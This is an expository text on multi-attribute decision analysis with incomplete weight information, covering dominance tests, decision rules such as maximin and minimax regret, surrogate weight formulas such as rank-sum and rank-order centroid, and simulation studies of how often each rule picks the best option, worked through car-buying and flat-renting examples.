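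Even when the running totals don't settle the choice, they limit the possible loss. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and one option's running totals are at least as high as every rival's for the first *r* of *n* attributes. A rival can then beat it by at most the combined weight of the remaining attributes, which under a ranking is at most (n − r)/n. Car 3 stays ahead for the first two of the four attributes, so the limit is half the scale, or 50 points. The limit is well above Car 3's largest possible loss to Car 2, which is 11 points, because it doesn't use the cars' scores on A3 and A4.

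### Bounds, ratios and incomplete rankings

Suppose the buyer adds that A1 should get at least 40% of the weight. This removes the last two corners of the ranked set and creates four new ones where w₁ = 0.4. Car 3's lead over Car 2 is 13.6 at (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), 9.8 at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0), 1.9 at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0) and 1.6 at (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). At the two remaining old corners, the lead is 52 and 30. The smallest lead is 1.6 points, so Car 3 dominates Car 2.

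The bound on w₁ is only just high enough to keep Car 3 ahead of Car 2. Car 2 does best when the other three attributes share the remaining weight equally, and Car 3's lead is then 84w₁ − 32. This reaches zero at w₁ = 8/21, or about 0.381.

A ratio can also settle the choice. If the buyer keeps the ranking and adds w₂ ≥ 2w₃, the corners become (1, 0, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), (2/5, 2/5, 1/5, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6). Car 3 leads at these corners by 52, 30, 9.8 and 2.7 points. Any minimum ratio of w₂ to w₃ above about 1.73 would be enough to settle the choice.

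When the person gives a range for each weight but no order, the analyst can find the worst case by hand. Suppose A1 and A2 each have between 30% and 50% of the weight, and A3 and A4 each have between 5% and 20%. To find Car 3's worst case against Car 2, the analyst gives every attribute its minimum weight, then assigns the remaining 30% where it most favors Car 2. A3 and A4 get another 15% each, which brings both to their maximum. With the resulting weights of (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), Car 3 trails by 2.8 points. If the buyer lowers the maximum for A3 to 15%, the last 5% goes to A2 instead. Car 3 then leads by 1.15 points even in its worst case, so it dominates Car 2.

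Incomplete rankings need a slightly longer version of the running-total rule. Suppose the buyer says that A1 and A2 each matter more than A3 and A4, but can't rank the attributes within either pair. The analyst adds up the differences over every group of attributes in which each member appears with everything the buyer ranked above it. These groups are A1 alone, A2 alone, A1 with A2, those two with either A3 or A4, and all four. Car 3's sums against Car 7 are all positive, so it still dominates Car 7. But against Car 8, its sum for A2 alone is −6, so Car 8 could score higher than Car 3 if A2 had nearly all the weight. The full ranking would have ruled out that weighting.

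Salo and Punkka's rank inclusion method allows answers such as "either A1 or A2 matters most". The analyst can then run the test twice, once on the weights where A1 has the largest share and once on those where A2 does. Car 3 beats Car 7 by at least 30 points in the first case and at least 1.5 in the second, so the analyst can eliminate Car 7 even with this vague answer.

The number of pieces can grow quickly. For example, 72 of the 120 possible orders of five attributes agree with "cost is among the three most important". Punkka and Salo (2013), in *Preference Programming with incomplete ordinal information*, use mixed integer linear programming, in which some variables can take only whole-number values. To represent "A1 or A2 matters most", an analyst can introduce a variable *y* that is either 0 or 1 and require, for every attribute *j*,

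w₁ ≥ wⱼ − y and w₂ ≥ wⱼ − (1 − y).

If *y* is 0, A1 must have the largest weight, and the condition on w₂ has no effect because no weight exceeds 1. If *y* is 1, the roles are reversed. The computer searches both cases within one program. An earlier manuscript, *Preference Programming with Incomplete Ordinal Information* (Punkka and Salo, 2004), also let people rank options on an attribute without scoring them, which is useful when the scores are uncertain too.

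### Options that can never be best

A non-dominated option may still not be potentially optimal, meaning that no allowed weights make it the best. Suppose a tenant scores three flats on location and size and hasn't said anything about the weights. The city flat scores 100 for location and 0 for size, the suburban flat scores 0 and 100, and the compromise flat scores 40 on both. Neither of the other flats dominates the compromise flat, because each scores 0 overall under some weights. But at least one of them always scores 50 or more, so the compromise flat, which always scores 40, is never the best.

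To test whether option *c* is potentially optimal, the analyst solves a different linear program:

maximise δ, subject to Σ wᵢ(vᵢ(c) − vᵢ(b)) ≥ δ for every other option *b*, with *w* admissible.

For any given weights, the largest possible δ is *c*'s lead over its strongest rival. The program finds the weights that maximize this lead. If the maximum is zero or more, *c* is potentially optimal. For the compromise flat, the maximum is −10, reached at equal weights, so this flat trails its strongest rival by at least 10 points whatever the tenant's weights are.

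Hazen links dominance with potential optimality in additive models. One such link follows from linear programming theory. When the admissible set is convex, an option is never best exactly when some mixture of its rivals beats it under every admissible weight vector. For example, a half-and-half mixture of the city and suburban flats would score 50 on both attributes, which beats a flat that scores 40 on both. The mixture is not an available option, but its total is the average of the two flats' totals, so under each weight vector at least one of them must also total more than 40.

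This link can fail if the set of allowed weights isn't convex. Suppose the compromise flat scored 60 on both attributes, and the tenant said that one attribute deserved at least 70% of the weight but couldn't say which. The compromise flat would still never be best, because whichever of the other two flats was stronger on that attribute would score at least 70. But no single mixture of those two flats would beat it in both cases.

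Toffano and Wilson (2022), in *Minimality and comparison of sets of multi-attribute vectors*, call an option possibly *strictly* optimal if it is the only winner under some allowed weights. If the compromise flat scored 50 on both attributes, it would tie for first place at equal weights and lose at all others, so it would be possibly optimal but not possibly strictly optimal. Toffano and Wilson prove that, for a weighted sum and a convex set of weights, the possibly strictly optimal options form the smallest shortlist whose best option is as good as the best on the full list, whatever the true weights are. This holds provided no two options always have the same total.

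Dominance can also hold between sets of options. If a traveller is choosing between Paris and Lisbon, and the best Paris hotel is at least as good as the best Lisbon hotel whatever the weights, the traveller could rule out Lisbon. This holds even if no single Paris hotel beats all the Lisbon hotels under every weight vector.

An option that can't be best can still be a reasonable choice. If the tenant must decide now and can't say anything about the weights, the compromise flat guarantees 40 points, while each of the others could score 0. Whether that guarantee is worth having depends on the tenant's attitude to uncertainty about their own weights.

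### Choosing among the remaining options

Analysts have proposed several rules for choosing when no option dominates all the others.

- Maximin means choosing the option whose lowest admissible total is highest.
- Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's largest possible regret is the most by which any rival could beat it under the same weights.
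- The central-value rule means choosing the option with the highest midpoint between its lowest and highest totals.
- Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) uses each option's winning share, which is the fraction of the admissible weights under which that option comes first.

Under the ranking, Car 3 is better than Car 2 by each of the first three rules. It has the higher minimum (66.25 against 37), the smaller maximum regret (11 against 52) and the higher midpoint (77.6 against 57.1). The rules can disagree, as in the example of the flats, where there is no information about the weights.

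| | City flat | Suburban flat | Compromise flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Highest total | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Midpoint | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Largest regret | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Winning share | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Maximin and minimax regret both favour the compromise flat, while the central-value rule and the winning share favour the other two. Salo and Hämäläinen call the original form of SMAA rather optimistic, because it excludes options that do fairly well under all the allowed weights but never come first. Later versions also measure how often an option comes second, third and so on.

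Maximin ranks each option only by its total under its worst admissible weights, however unlikely those weights are. The ranking also depends on where the analyst puts the zero of each scale. Suppose the analyst adds 50 points to every flat's location score. The differences between flats stay the same, so dominance and regret do too. But the lowest totals become 0 for the city flat, 50 for the suburban flat and 40 for the compromise flat, so maximin now ranks the suburban flat first. The same shift can change the central-value ranking, which uses each flat's minimum and maximum totals. The central-value rule also gives those two extremes equal importance, regardless of how many weight vectors lie near each.

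Minimax regret avoids the zero-point problem but depends on which other options are available. Salo and Hämäläinen give an example with two attributes and no information about weights. Option 1 scores (0.4, 0.6) and option 2 scores (0.6, 0.3), so their largest regrets are 0.2 and 0.3, and option 1 wins. If the analyst adds an option that scores (0.8, 0.1), option 1's largest regret rises to 0.4 while option 2's stays at 0.3. The new option's largest regret is 0.5, so option 2 now wins.

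The order of options by winning share can reverse in the same way. In another of their examples, option A scores (0.7, 0) and wins under 7/13 of the weights, while option B scores (0, 0.6) and wins under the other 6/13. Adding option C, which scores (0.6, 0.225), takes 3/13 from A and 1/13 from B. B then wins under 5/13 of the weights, and A and C under 4/13 each.

Salo and Hämäläinen conclude that people who find such reversals unacceptable should favor rules that evaluate each option separately, such as maximin and central value. These rules prevent reversals only if adding an option doesn't change the range over which the analyst scores each attribute.

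A winning share also requires a probability distribution over the weights. Analysts often treat equal volumes of the admissible set as equally likely, but the person's unstated preferences may lie in a small part of it. The share also ignores margins, so a win by one point counts as much as a win by fifty. Maximising the expected total takes margins into account. Salo and Hämäläinen associate this expected-value rule with Weber's *A Method of Multiattribute Decision Making with Incomplete Information* (1985), in which people rated whole hypothetical options and Weber worked back to the set of utility functions that fitted their ratings. When only the weights are uncertain, an option's expected total equals its total under the average weights, because the total is linear in the weights. The rule then needs only those averages, not a full distribution.

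Analysts usually estimate winning shares by drawing random admissible weight vectors and counting how often each option wins. Vetschera, Sarabando and Dias (2014), in *Levels of incomplete information in group decision models*, do this for groups, where each weight is a member's influence and each score is that member's valuation of an option. Their method also gives the proportion of vectors under which one option beats another. They warn that a proportion of 100% in a sample is only approximate evidence of dominance. For example, if the second option wins in 0.1% of the set, 1,000 random draws will miss that region about 37% of the time, whereas linear programming would find it.

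Sarabando and Dias study two rules that ignore small losses. An option is quasi-optimal with tolerance ε if its largest regret is at most ε. Option *a* quasi-dominates option *b* if *b* can never beat *a* by more than ε but *a* can beat *b* by more than ε, or if *a* always beats *b* by any margin. With a tolerance of 11 points, Car 3 is quasi-optimal and quasi-dominates Car 2. With a tolerance of 10, it meets neither condition, because Car 2 can beat it by 11.

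Quasi-dominance can form a cycle. Suppose there are three attributes, any weights are possible, and the tolerance is 10 points. Option X scores (0, 12, 6), Y scores (6, 0, 12) and Z scores (12, 6, 0). X can beat Y by up to 12 points but lose to it by at most 6, so X quasi-dominates Y. Likewise, Y quasi-dominates Z and Z quasi-dominates X. An analyst who discarded every quasi-dominated option would have no options left. Sarabando and Dias therefore suggest looking for quasi-optimal options first, with a tolerance of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and discarding quasi-dominated options only if no option is quasi-optimal.

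None of these rules is clearly right in general. Salo and Hämäläinen mention simulations in which rules using central values lost the least on average, but the simulations assumed, among other things, that the options were uncorrelated. They also point out that members of a group may argue for whichever rule favours their preferred option, and suggest agreeing on the rules in advance.

An analyst who doesn't want to rely on any of these rules can report the best and worst rank each option can achieve. *Rank-based information in multi-attribute decision and efficiency analysis* (2012) develops optimisation models for these ranking intervals, partly because many decision rules depend on normalisation. Given the ranking of the four attributes, Cars 2 and 3 can each come first or second, and Cars 7 and 8 can each come third or fourth, so the buyer only has to choose between Cars 2 and 3.

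### Finding the next question

The analyst can use maximum regret to decide whether more questions are worthwhile. If the buyer takes Car 3 now, the loss compared with the best car is at most 11 points under any weights the answers allow. Salo and Hämäläinen recommend stopping when the possible loss is small enough, and otherwise asking questions that are likely to reduce the number of non-dominated options.

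The analyst can decide what to ask next by looking at the weights that produce the largest regret. Car 2 beats Car 3 by the most when all four weights are equal, and most of that margin comes from its 71-point lead on A3. The analyst should therefore ask whether A3 could matter as much as A1 or A2. Asking how A3 compares with A4 would be less useful, because Car 2 could still win by 7.9 points even if the buyer said that A3 mattered at least twice as much as A4.

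The analyst can get both of the answers that settled the choice earlier by asking concrete questions. The analyst can test whether w₁ ≥ 0.4 by asking the buyer to choose between two imaginary cars, one that scores 100 on A1 and 0 on everything else, and one that scores 40 on everything. Their totals are 100w₁ and 40, so w₁ is at least 0.4 if the buyer prefers the first. To test whether w₂ ≥ 2w₃, the analyst can ask whether raising A2 from 0 to 50 is worth at least as much as raising A3 from 0 to 100.

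The second question is better for this buyer, whose true weights are (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). The two imaginary cars in the first question both total exactly 40, so a small error could produce the wrong answer. In the second, the improvement in A2 is worth 20 points and the improvement in A3 only 10. The analyst doesn't know the true weights, but can watch for hesitation and try another question.

It also helps to know which new answers would be consistent with the old ones. If the person has said that A matters between half and twice as much as B, and that C matters exactly twice as much as B, then C must matter between one and four times as much as A. Salo and Hämäläinen call such limits consistency bounds. They warn against questioning people much more thoroughly about some attributes than about others. If the analyst has asked little about the attributes on which an option is strong, the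 option's lowest possible total may be small for that reason alone.

Another approach is to show the person several real options and ask for their favourite. Each answer adds a linear constraint on the weights for every option they reject. Toffano and Wilson recommend leaving out any option that is not strictly best under at least one allowed set of weights. For example, no weights would fit the answer if the tenant chose the compromise flat that scores 40 on both attributes, and only equal weights would fit if that flat scored 50 on both.

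The most direct question is which of the two remaining cars the buyer prefers. Only this question, or an equivalent one, is certain to settle the choice whatever the answer. But the buyer may have gone to the analyst because they couldn't answer it. The questions about A1's share and about A2 and A3 are easier, but they settle the choice only if the answer is yes. After a "no", equal weights would still be admissible and Car 3's largest regret would still be 11 points.

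## Turning a ranking into numerical weights

A buyer who can only rank the four attributes still has to choose between Car 2 and Car 3. An analyst can settle the choice by converting the ranking into a single set of numerical weights, called surrogate weights, and adding up the weighted scores as usual. The formula for these weights uses only the order of the attributes, so two buyers with the same ranking get the same weights. Every common formula keeps the weights in ranked order, so none places a car above one that dominates it. The formulas differ in how steeply the weights fall from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and the choice between Cars 2 and 3 depends on that steepness.

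### The formulas

Let *i* be an attribute's rank, with 1 for the most important. Equal weights, wᵢ = 1/n, ignore the order. They require no questions and make a useful baseline.

Rank-sum weights fall in equal steps. The last attribute gets one point, the one above it two, and so on up to *n* points for the first. Dividing by the total gives

wᵢ = 2(n + 1 − i) / (n(n + 1)).

Llamazares notes that the Borda count, a voting rule, awards points in the same way. Llamazares also derives the rank-sum weights by requiring that every drop from one weight to the next, and the last weight itself, be at least ε. As ε grows, the admissible set shrinks, and at the largest possible ε only the rank-sum weights remain.

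Rank reciprocal weights are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on:

wᵢ = (1/i) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n).

The first attribute counts twice as much as the second and three times as much as the third. If a person had said that w₁ ≥ 2w₂ ≥ 3w₃ and so on down the list, these would be the weights closest to equal that fit.

Stillwell and Edwards also wanted a formula whose steepness the analyst could adjust. Their rank exponent weights raise the rank-sum points to a power *p*:

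wᵢ = (n + 1 − i)ᵖ / Σₖ (n + 1 − k)ᵖ.

With *p* = 0 the weights are equal, with *p* = 1 they are rank-sum weights, and with larger values they fall more steeply with rank. The analyst asks for the top attribute's weight and solves for *p* numerically. If the buyer says 0.5, *p* is about 1.73. The top weight then matches the buyer's answer, but the others can be off. Stillwell and Edwards tried the formula on the average weights that ten nuclear specialists had given to seven attributes of waste disposal sites. It matched the top weight of 0.267 but gave the last attribute 0.028, about half the specialists' average of 0.055.

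The formula also needs the top attribute's weight, which John and Edwards doubted people could supply. Stillwell and Edwards suggest a less demanding variant, in which the stated weight is used only to choose among equal, rank-sum and rank reciprocal weights. *Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach for Multi-Attribute Decision-Making under Incomplete Preference Information* (Wang, 2024) reports that many studies don't ask for the weight and instead fix *p* at 1.17.

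Rank-order centroid (ROC) weights, which Barron proposed in 1992, are the average of the corners of the set that the ranking allows. Corner *k* splits the weight equally among the top *k* attributes. The attribute in place *i* therefore has weight 1/k in corners *i* to *n*, and zero in the corners before those. Its average over all *n* corners is

wᵢ = (1/n)(1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n) = (1/n) Σ_{j≥i} 1/j.

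With four attributes, the last weight is ¼ × ¼ = 0.0625, the third is ¼ × (⅓ + ¼) = 0.146, and so on up the ranking. Car 3's lead over Car 2 is likewise the average of its leads at the corners (52, 30, −3.7 and −11), which is 16.8. Rank-sum weights instead give the corners shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with the largest on equal weights, which reduces the lead to 5.7.

The sum reciprocal formula adds the rank-sum and rank reciprocal patterns together:

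wᵢ = (1/i + (n + 1 − i)/n) / Σₖ (1/k + (n + 1 − k)/n).

Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, describe it as a compromise between two formulas that suit opposite kinds of decision maker. The mixture favors rank-sum weights, which make up 55% of it with four attributes and 65% with ten.

In geometric weighting, each weight is a constant multiple *s* of the one ranked above it, so wᵢ = sⁱ⁻¹ / (1 + s + … + sⁿ⁻¹), with *s* between 0 and 1. Lakmayer and Danielson (2025), in *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, chose s = 0.75 for their general comparisons but say other values are also reasonable.

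For the cars, the formulas give the following weights and leads.

| Formula | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | Car 3's lead over Car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | −11.0 |
| Geometric, s = 0.75 | 0.366 | 0.274 | 0.206 | 0.154 | 1.5 |
| Rank-sum | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 5.7 |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.436 | 0.273 | 0.182 | 0.109 | 8.4 |
| Rank reciprocal | 0.480 | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.120 | 11.6 |
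| Rank exponent, top weight 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.304 | 0.151 | 0.045 | 16.2 |
| ROC | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 | 16.8 |
| Geometric, s = 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 18.2 |

Under the buyer's true weights of (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), the lead is 13.6. Every formula that uses the order picks the right car, though geometric weights do so only if *s* is below about 0.776. An analyst who set *s* at 0.8 would recommend Car 2, so the value of an adjustable parameter needs some justification.

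### What the formulas assume about the missing weights

ROC weights are the exact average of the admissible weight vectors if every admissible vector is equally likely. Each admissible vector is a mixture of the corners, with shares t₁, …, tₙ that sum to 1. The weights are a linear function of the shares, so a flat distribution over the weights is also a flat distribution over the shares. That distribution is symmetric in the shares, so each share averages 1/n, and the average vector is the average of the corners, which is the ROC vector.

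Choosing by ROC weights is therefore the same as using the expected-value rule with this flat distribution. Llamazares cites the related result that totals based on the centroid have the smallest average squared error.

Roberts and Goodwin (2002), in *Weight Approximations in Multi-attribute Decision Models*, illustrate the same assumption with a stick of length 1 cut at n − 1 random points. If you repeat this many times and sort the pieces by length each time, the average length at each rank approaches the ROC weight for that rank. With two attributes, the longer piece is equally likely to be any length from 0.5 to 1, so it averages 0.75.

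People may not think of their weights as shares of a fixed total, however. In direct rating, a person typically gives the top attribute 100 points and each of the others anything up to 100, and the analyst divides by the sum afterwards. If there are two attributes and every rating for the second is equally likely, the top weight averages

∫₀¹ du / (1 + u) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693,

which is closer to the rank-sum weight of 0.667 than to the ROC weight of 0.75.

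The link with rank-sum weights holds for any number of attributes. Suppose you repeatedly draw *n* independent numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and sort each set. The averages at each rank are evenly spaced, from n/(n + 1) for the largest down to 1/(n + 1) for the smallest. Dividing these averages by their total, n/2, gives the rank-sum weights exactly. The match is only approximate in practice because the analyst divides each set of draws by its own total before averaging. It improves as attributes are added, and Roberts and Goodwin recommend rank-sum weights as a practical substitute when there are many.

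Lakmayer and Danielson generated a million weight vectors in each of these two ways, sorted the weights in each vector, and averaged the weights at each rank. The table compares their averages for six attributes with the weights from the formulas.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, fixed total | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| ROC | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
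| Simulated, independent draws | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Rank-sum | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, says that the centroid can be seen as a neutral compromise because it doesn't arbitrarily favour any corner. Both of these procedures spread something evenly, yet their top weights differ by more than a third, so what counts as neutral depends on what the analyst chooses to spread.

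Danielson and Ekenberg treat the two procedures as models of how people hold preferences. Some people might divide a fixed total among the attributes, while others might give each attribute as many points as they like. Since nobody knows which model fits a given person, they argue for the sum reciprocal because it works tolerably under both. This seems a sensible hedge, but there is little evidence about real people. Roberts and Goodwin say they know of no empirical evidence that weights follow a uniform distribution, though they cite a finding by Doyle and colleagues that people produce different weights when they divide a fixed total than when they rate attributes directly.

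Under the rank-sum, rank reciprocal and sum reciprocal formulas, the top-ranked attribute's weight is always *n* times the lowest-ranked attribute's. Under ROC it is n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) times as large, which is about 8 times for four attributes and 29 times for ten. Roberts and Goodwin repeat Belton and Stewart's objection that the lowest attribute hardly affects the decision under ROC, and add that analysts would usually drop an attribute that mattered so little.

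The opposite mistake is to leave an irrelevant attribute in the ranking, since every formula here will give it a positive weight. Stillwell and Edwards therefore start by deleting any attribute the person would give a weight of zero. An irrelevant fifth attribute would lower A1's rank-sum weight from 0.40 to 0.33 and its ROC weight from 0.52 to 0.46. It would also change the ratio of A1's weight to A2's under both formulas, though not under rank reciprocal or geometric weights.

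### Ties, incomplete rankings and bounds

Stillwell and Edwards handle ties by averaging the ranks. If A1 ties with A2, and A3 with A4, the ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5, and the rank-sum weights are (0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15). In the centroid method, each tie sets the two weights equal. The admissible weights then form a line segment from (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) to equal weights, and the centroid is its midpoint, (0.375, 0.375, 0.125, 0.125).

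A buyer who ranks A1 and A2 above A3 and A4, but can't compare the attributes within either pair, leaves four complete orders possible. Each takes up an equal part of the admissible set, so the analyst can average the ROC weights for the four orders, which gives (0.396, 0.396, 0.104, 0.104). If the buyer says only that cost is among the three most important of five attributes, the same method gives cost the average of the top three ROC weights, 0.29, and the other attributes about 0.18 each.

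Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, point out that the centroid idea extends to partial rankings and other partial information. Some of these extensions are easy to compute. Llamazares shows that if the last weight must be at least ε, each centroid weight is ε plus (1 − nε) times the ROC weight. If the buyer adds w₂ ≥ 2w₃ to the full ranking, the set of allowed weights still has four corners, and their average is (0.558, 0.308, 0.092, 0.042).

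Llamazares also covers answers about the gaps between weights. Suppose the buyer says that each drop in weight is at least as large as the next, counting the last weight as the final drop. The corners are then (1, 0, 0, 0), (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 0) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and their centroid is (0.642, 0.242, 0.092, 0.025). Car 3 leads Car 2 by at least 5.7 points at all four corners, so it dominates Car 2, and the centroid isn't needed to compare them.

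Averaging the corners gives the true centroid of a triangle and of its higher-dimensional counterparts, but not of most other shapes. Suppose the buyer adds to the full ranking that A1 deserves at least 40% of the weight. The set now has six corners, and A1's average weight over them is 0.517, down from 0.521, even though adding a minimum should not lower the estimate. The average falls because four of the six corners lie where A1's weight is exactly 0.4, and each counts as much as the corner where A1 has all the weight. The true centroid is (0.557, 0.263, 0.128, 0.051).

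Sampling avoids the problem. To draw a random weight vector for n attributes, a computer picks n − 1 random points between 0 and 1, measures the gaps between neighbouring points (counting 0 and 1 as points), and assigns the gaps, largest first, to the attributes in order of rank. It discards any vector that violates a bound and averages the rest. In this example, it would keep about 82% of the draws. An analyst who finds independent ratings more believable can sample those instead.

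A centroid can mislead when the admissible set isn't convex. If a tenant says that either location or size deserves at least 70% of the weight, the centroid is (0.5, 0.5), which the tenant has ruled out. A better approach is to compute a centroid for each case and check whether both lead to the same choice.

### "Slightly" and "much" more important

Many people can give more information than a ranking. Danielson and Ekenberg let them describe the gap between each attribute and the next in words, then convert the words into steps: none for "equally important", one for "slightly more important", two for "clearly more important" and three for "much more important". The top attribute takes position 1 on a scale, and each later attribute is placed below the previous one by the number of steps between them.

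Write qᵢ for an attribute's position and Q for the last position in use. The cardinal version of the rank-sum formula is

wᵢ = (Q + 1 − qᵢ) / Σⱼ (Q + 1 − qⱼ),

and the cardinal sum reciprocal is

wᵢ = (1/qᵢ + (Q + 1 − qᵢ)/Q) / Σⱼ (1/qⱼ + (Q + 1 − qⱼ)/Q).

The car buyer might say that A1 and A2 are equally important, that both are much more important than A3, and that A3 and A4 are equal. The positions are 1, 1, 4 and 4, and both formulas return (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), the buyer's true weights.

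That is partly luck, because "much more important" has no fixed size in this system. Suppose instead that A1 is slightly more important than A2, A2 much more important than A3, and A3 slightly more important than A4. The positions are 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the cardinal rank-sum weights are (0.429, 0.357, 0.143, 0.071). "Much more important" now means 2.5 times the weight, where before it meant four times. The extra information still increases Car 3's lead, from 5.7 points under the plain rank-sum formula to 12.6.

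Danielson and Ekenberg also define a cardinal version of ROC. It computes ROC weights for all Q positions, keeps those for the positions in use and rescales them to sum to 1. The resulting weights are not an average over the weights that fit the person's answers, so the main justification for ROC doesn't apply to them.

In an older method by Simos, people put cards for the attributes in order and insert blank cards where they see a larger gap. One blank card doubles the difference between neighbours and two triple it. Danielson and Ekenberg object that the method picks only one of the many weight vectors that could fit the arrangement. In a revised version by Figueira and Roy, people also state how many times more important the top attribute is than the bottom one, which is the kind of numerical judgement that rankings were meant to avoid.

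### When the scores are rankings too

Sometimes people can't score the options either, and can only rank them on each attribute. The ordinal priority approach handles this case with a linear program. For one person, it assigns a weight to each pair of an attribute ranked *s* and an option ranked *r* on that attribute. It chooses the weights that maximize the smallest product of *s*, *r* and the gap between an option's weight and the next-ranked option's weight on the same attribute.

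At the solution, all the products are equal, so each gap is proportional to 1/(s·r). Adding the gaps from the last option to the one in place *r* gives a weight proportional to (1/s)(1/r + … + 1/K), where K is the number of options. So, as Wang proves, when there are no ties or missing ranks, the method gives each attribute its rank reciprocal weight and splits that weight among the options by ROC.

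When only Cars 2 and 3 are compared, the better car on each attribute gets three quarters of that attribute's weight. Car 3 is better on A1 and A2, which together have 72% of the weight, so it scores 0.61 to Car 2's 0.39. But the method ignores the size of each lead. Car 3's 8-point lead on A2 counts in the same way as Car 2's 71-point lead on A3, so an analyst who has usable scores should keep them.

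### Checking the choice

Trying all the formulas takes only a minute. If the best option stays the same under rank-sum, sum reciprocal, rank reciprocal and ROC weights, the choice of formula doesn't matter for this decision. This agreement is weaker than dominance, though, since Car 3 is best under all four formulas but loses to Car 2 under equal weights. For a fuller test, the analyst can simulate many admissible weight vectors on the actual table of scores. *Linear Inequalities And The Analysis Of Multi-Attribute Value Matrices* (1999) describes an Excel-based simulation called EMAR that checks ROC weights in this way, and extends it to answers other than strict rankings.

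If Car 2 scored 57 on A1 instead of 37, it would win by 2.3 points under rank-sum weights and 0.4 under sum reciprocal weights, but Car 3 would win by 2.0 under rank reciprocal weights and 6.4 under ROC weights. The ranking alone would no longer support a confident answer, and averaging the formulas would only hide that. It would be more useful to ask the buyer another question. The first two formulas give A1 a weight of at most 0.436, and the other two give it at least 0.48, so the analyst could use a pair of imaginary cars, as before, to test whether A1 deserves at least 46% of the weight. If it does, the most the buyer could lose by taking Car 3 falls from 16 points to 2.6.

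## How often each rule picks the right option

In the 1970s several psychologists argued that the choice of weights makes little difference. As Stillwell and Edwards recount, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reported in 1974 that equal weights, and even random ones, performed almost as well as the best possible weights in graduate admissions, psychiatric diagnosis and an abstract decision task. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth added that equal weights need no data to estimate, contain no estimation error and can't put two attributes in the wrong order. Wainer's theorem then seemed to prove that weights matter little when attributes correlate positively. If these findings applied to choices, an analyst could skip ranking the attributes.

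### Why equal weights fail for choices

Seaver's 1973 simulation had already given a reason to doubt that equal weights are good enough for choosing an option. Among the 100 non-dominated options, totals from equal weights correlated with the true totals at only 0.51, far below the figure for weights in the right order. Reversing the order was far worse than ignoring it, with correlations of 0.34 across all 1,000 options and −0.16 among the non-dominated ones.

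McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, worked out the mathematics for two attributes. Suppose their scores have equal variance and correlation ρ, and the first attribute's true weight is *w*. Totals under equal weights then correlate with the true totals at

r = √((1 + ρ)/2) / √(1 − 2(1 − ρ)w(1 − w)).

With w = 0.75, this comes to 0.96 if ρ is 0.5, 0.89 if ρ is 0, and 0.36 if ρ is −0.93. McClelland got the value −0.93 from options spread evenly along a quarter circle, where the squares of the two scores add up to 1, so every gain on one attribute means a loss on the other.

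The value lost matters more than the correlation, though, because a chooser only needs the best option. On the quarter circle, the best option for a person with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25 scores 0.95 and 0.32, for a weighted total of 0.79. Equal weights select the option that scores 0.71 on both, which loses about a tenth of that value. Reversing the weights loses 40%. Rank-sum weights, which are 2/3 and 1/3 here, lose only 1%. McClelland found that when the smaller true weight is 0.25, any estimate of it between 0.1 and 0.4 keeps at least 95% of the value.

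The loss from equal weights also depends on how severe the trade-off is. If some option is nearly perfect on both attributes, choosing with equal weights picks it out, and in McClelland's mildest case this secures at least 91.7% of the value. If the frontier is almost a straight line, equal weights lose 11% even when the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4, because a small change in the weights moves the best option from the middle of the line to one end.

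McClelland also used real cases. In one, experts had scored 80 types of police ammunition on stopping power and on how little lasting injury they caused. Whatever the weights, the best option was one of the same three. If a police force gave stopping power 70% of the weight, equal weights would pick an option worth 65% as much as the best one. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3, in the right order, would always pick one worth at least 88% as much as the best. In another case, the Automobile Club of Southern California had weighted 11 attributes of 24 cars. By the club's weights, the best car was worth 68 points. Rank-sum weights picked that car, while equal weights picked one worth 59.

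In these results, equal weights have a poor record of picking the right option, and the order of the weights seems to be the most valuable thing to ask about. This doesn't refute Wainer's theorem, which concerns prediction.

### How the simulations work

Two or three real cases can't say which formula is best at turning an order into weights. Danielson and Ekenberg credit Barron and Barrett with introducing systematic simulation for this purpose in 1996, and most later studies follow roughly the same steps:

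1. Fix the number of attributes and options, and draw each option's score on each attribute at random, usually evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Draw a random set of weights, treat them as the person's true weights, and find the option with the highest total.
3. Give each rule only the scores and the order of the weights, and see which option it picks.
4. Count a hit if that is the truly best option. If it isn't, record how much value the person would lose.
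5. Repeat this thousands of times.

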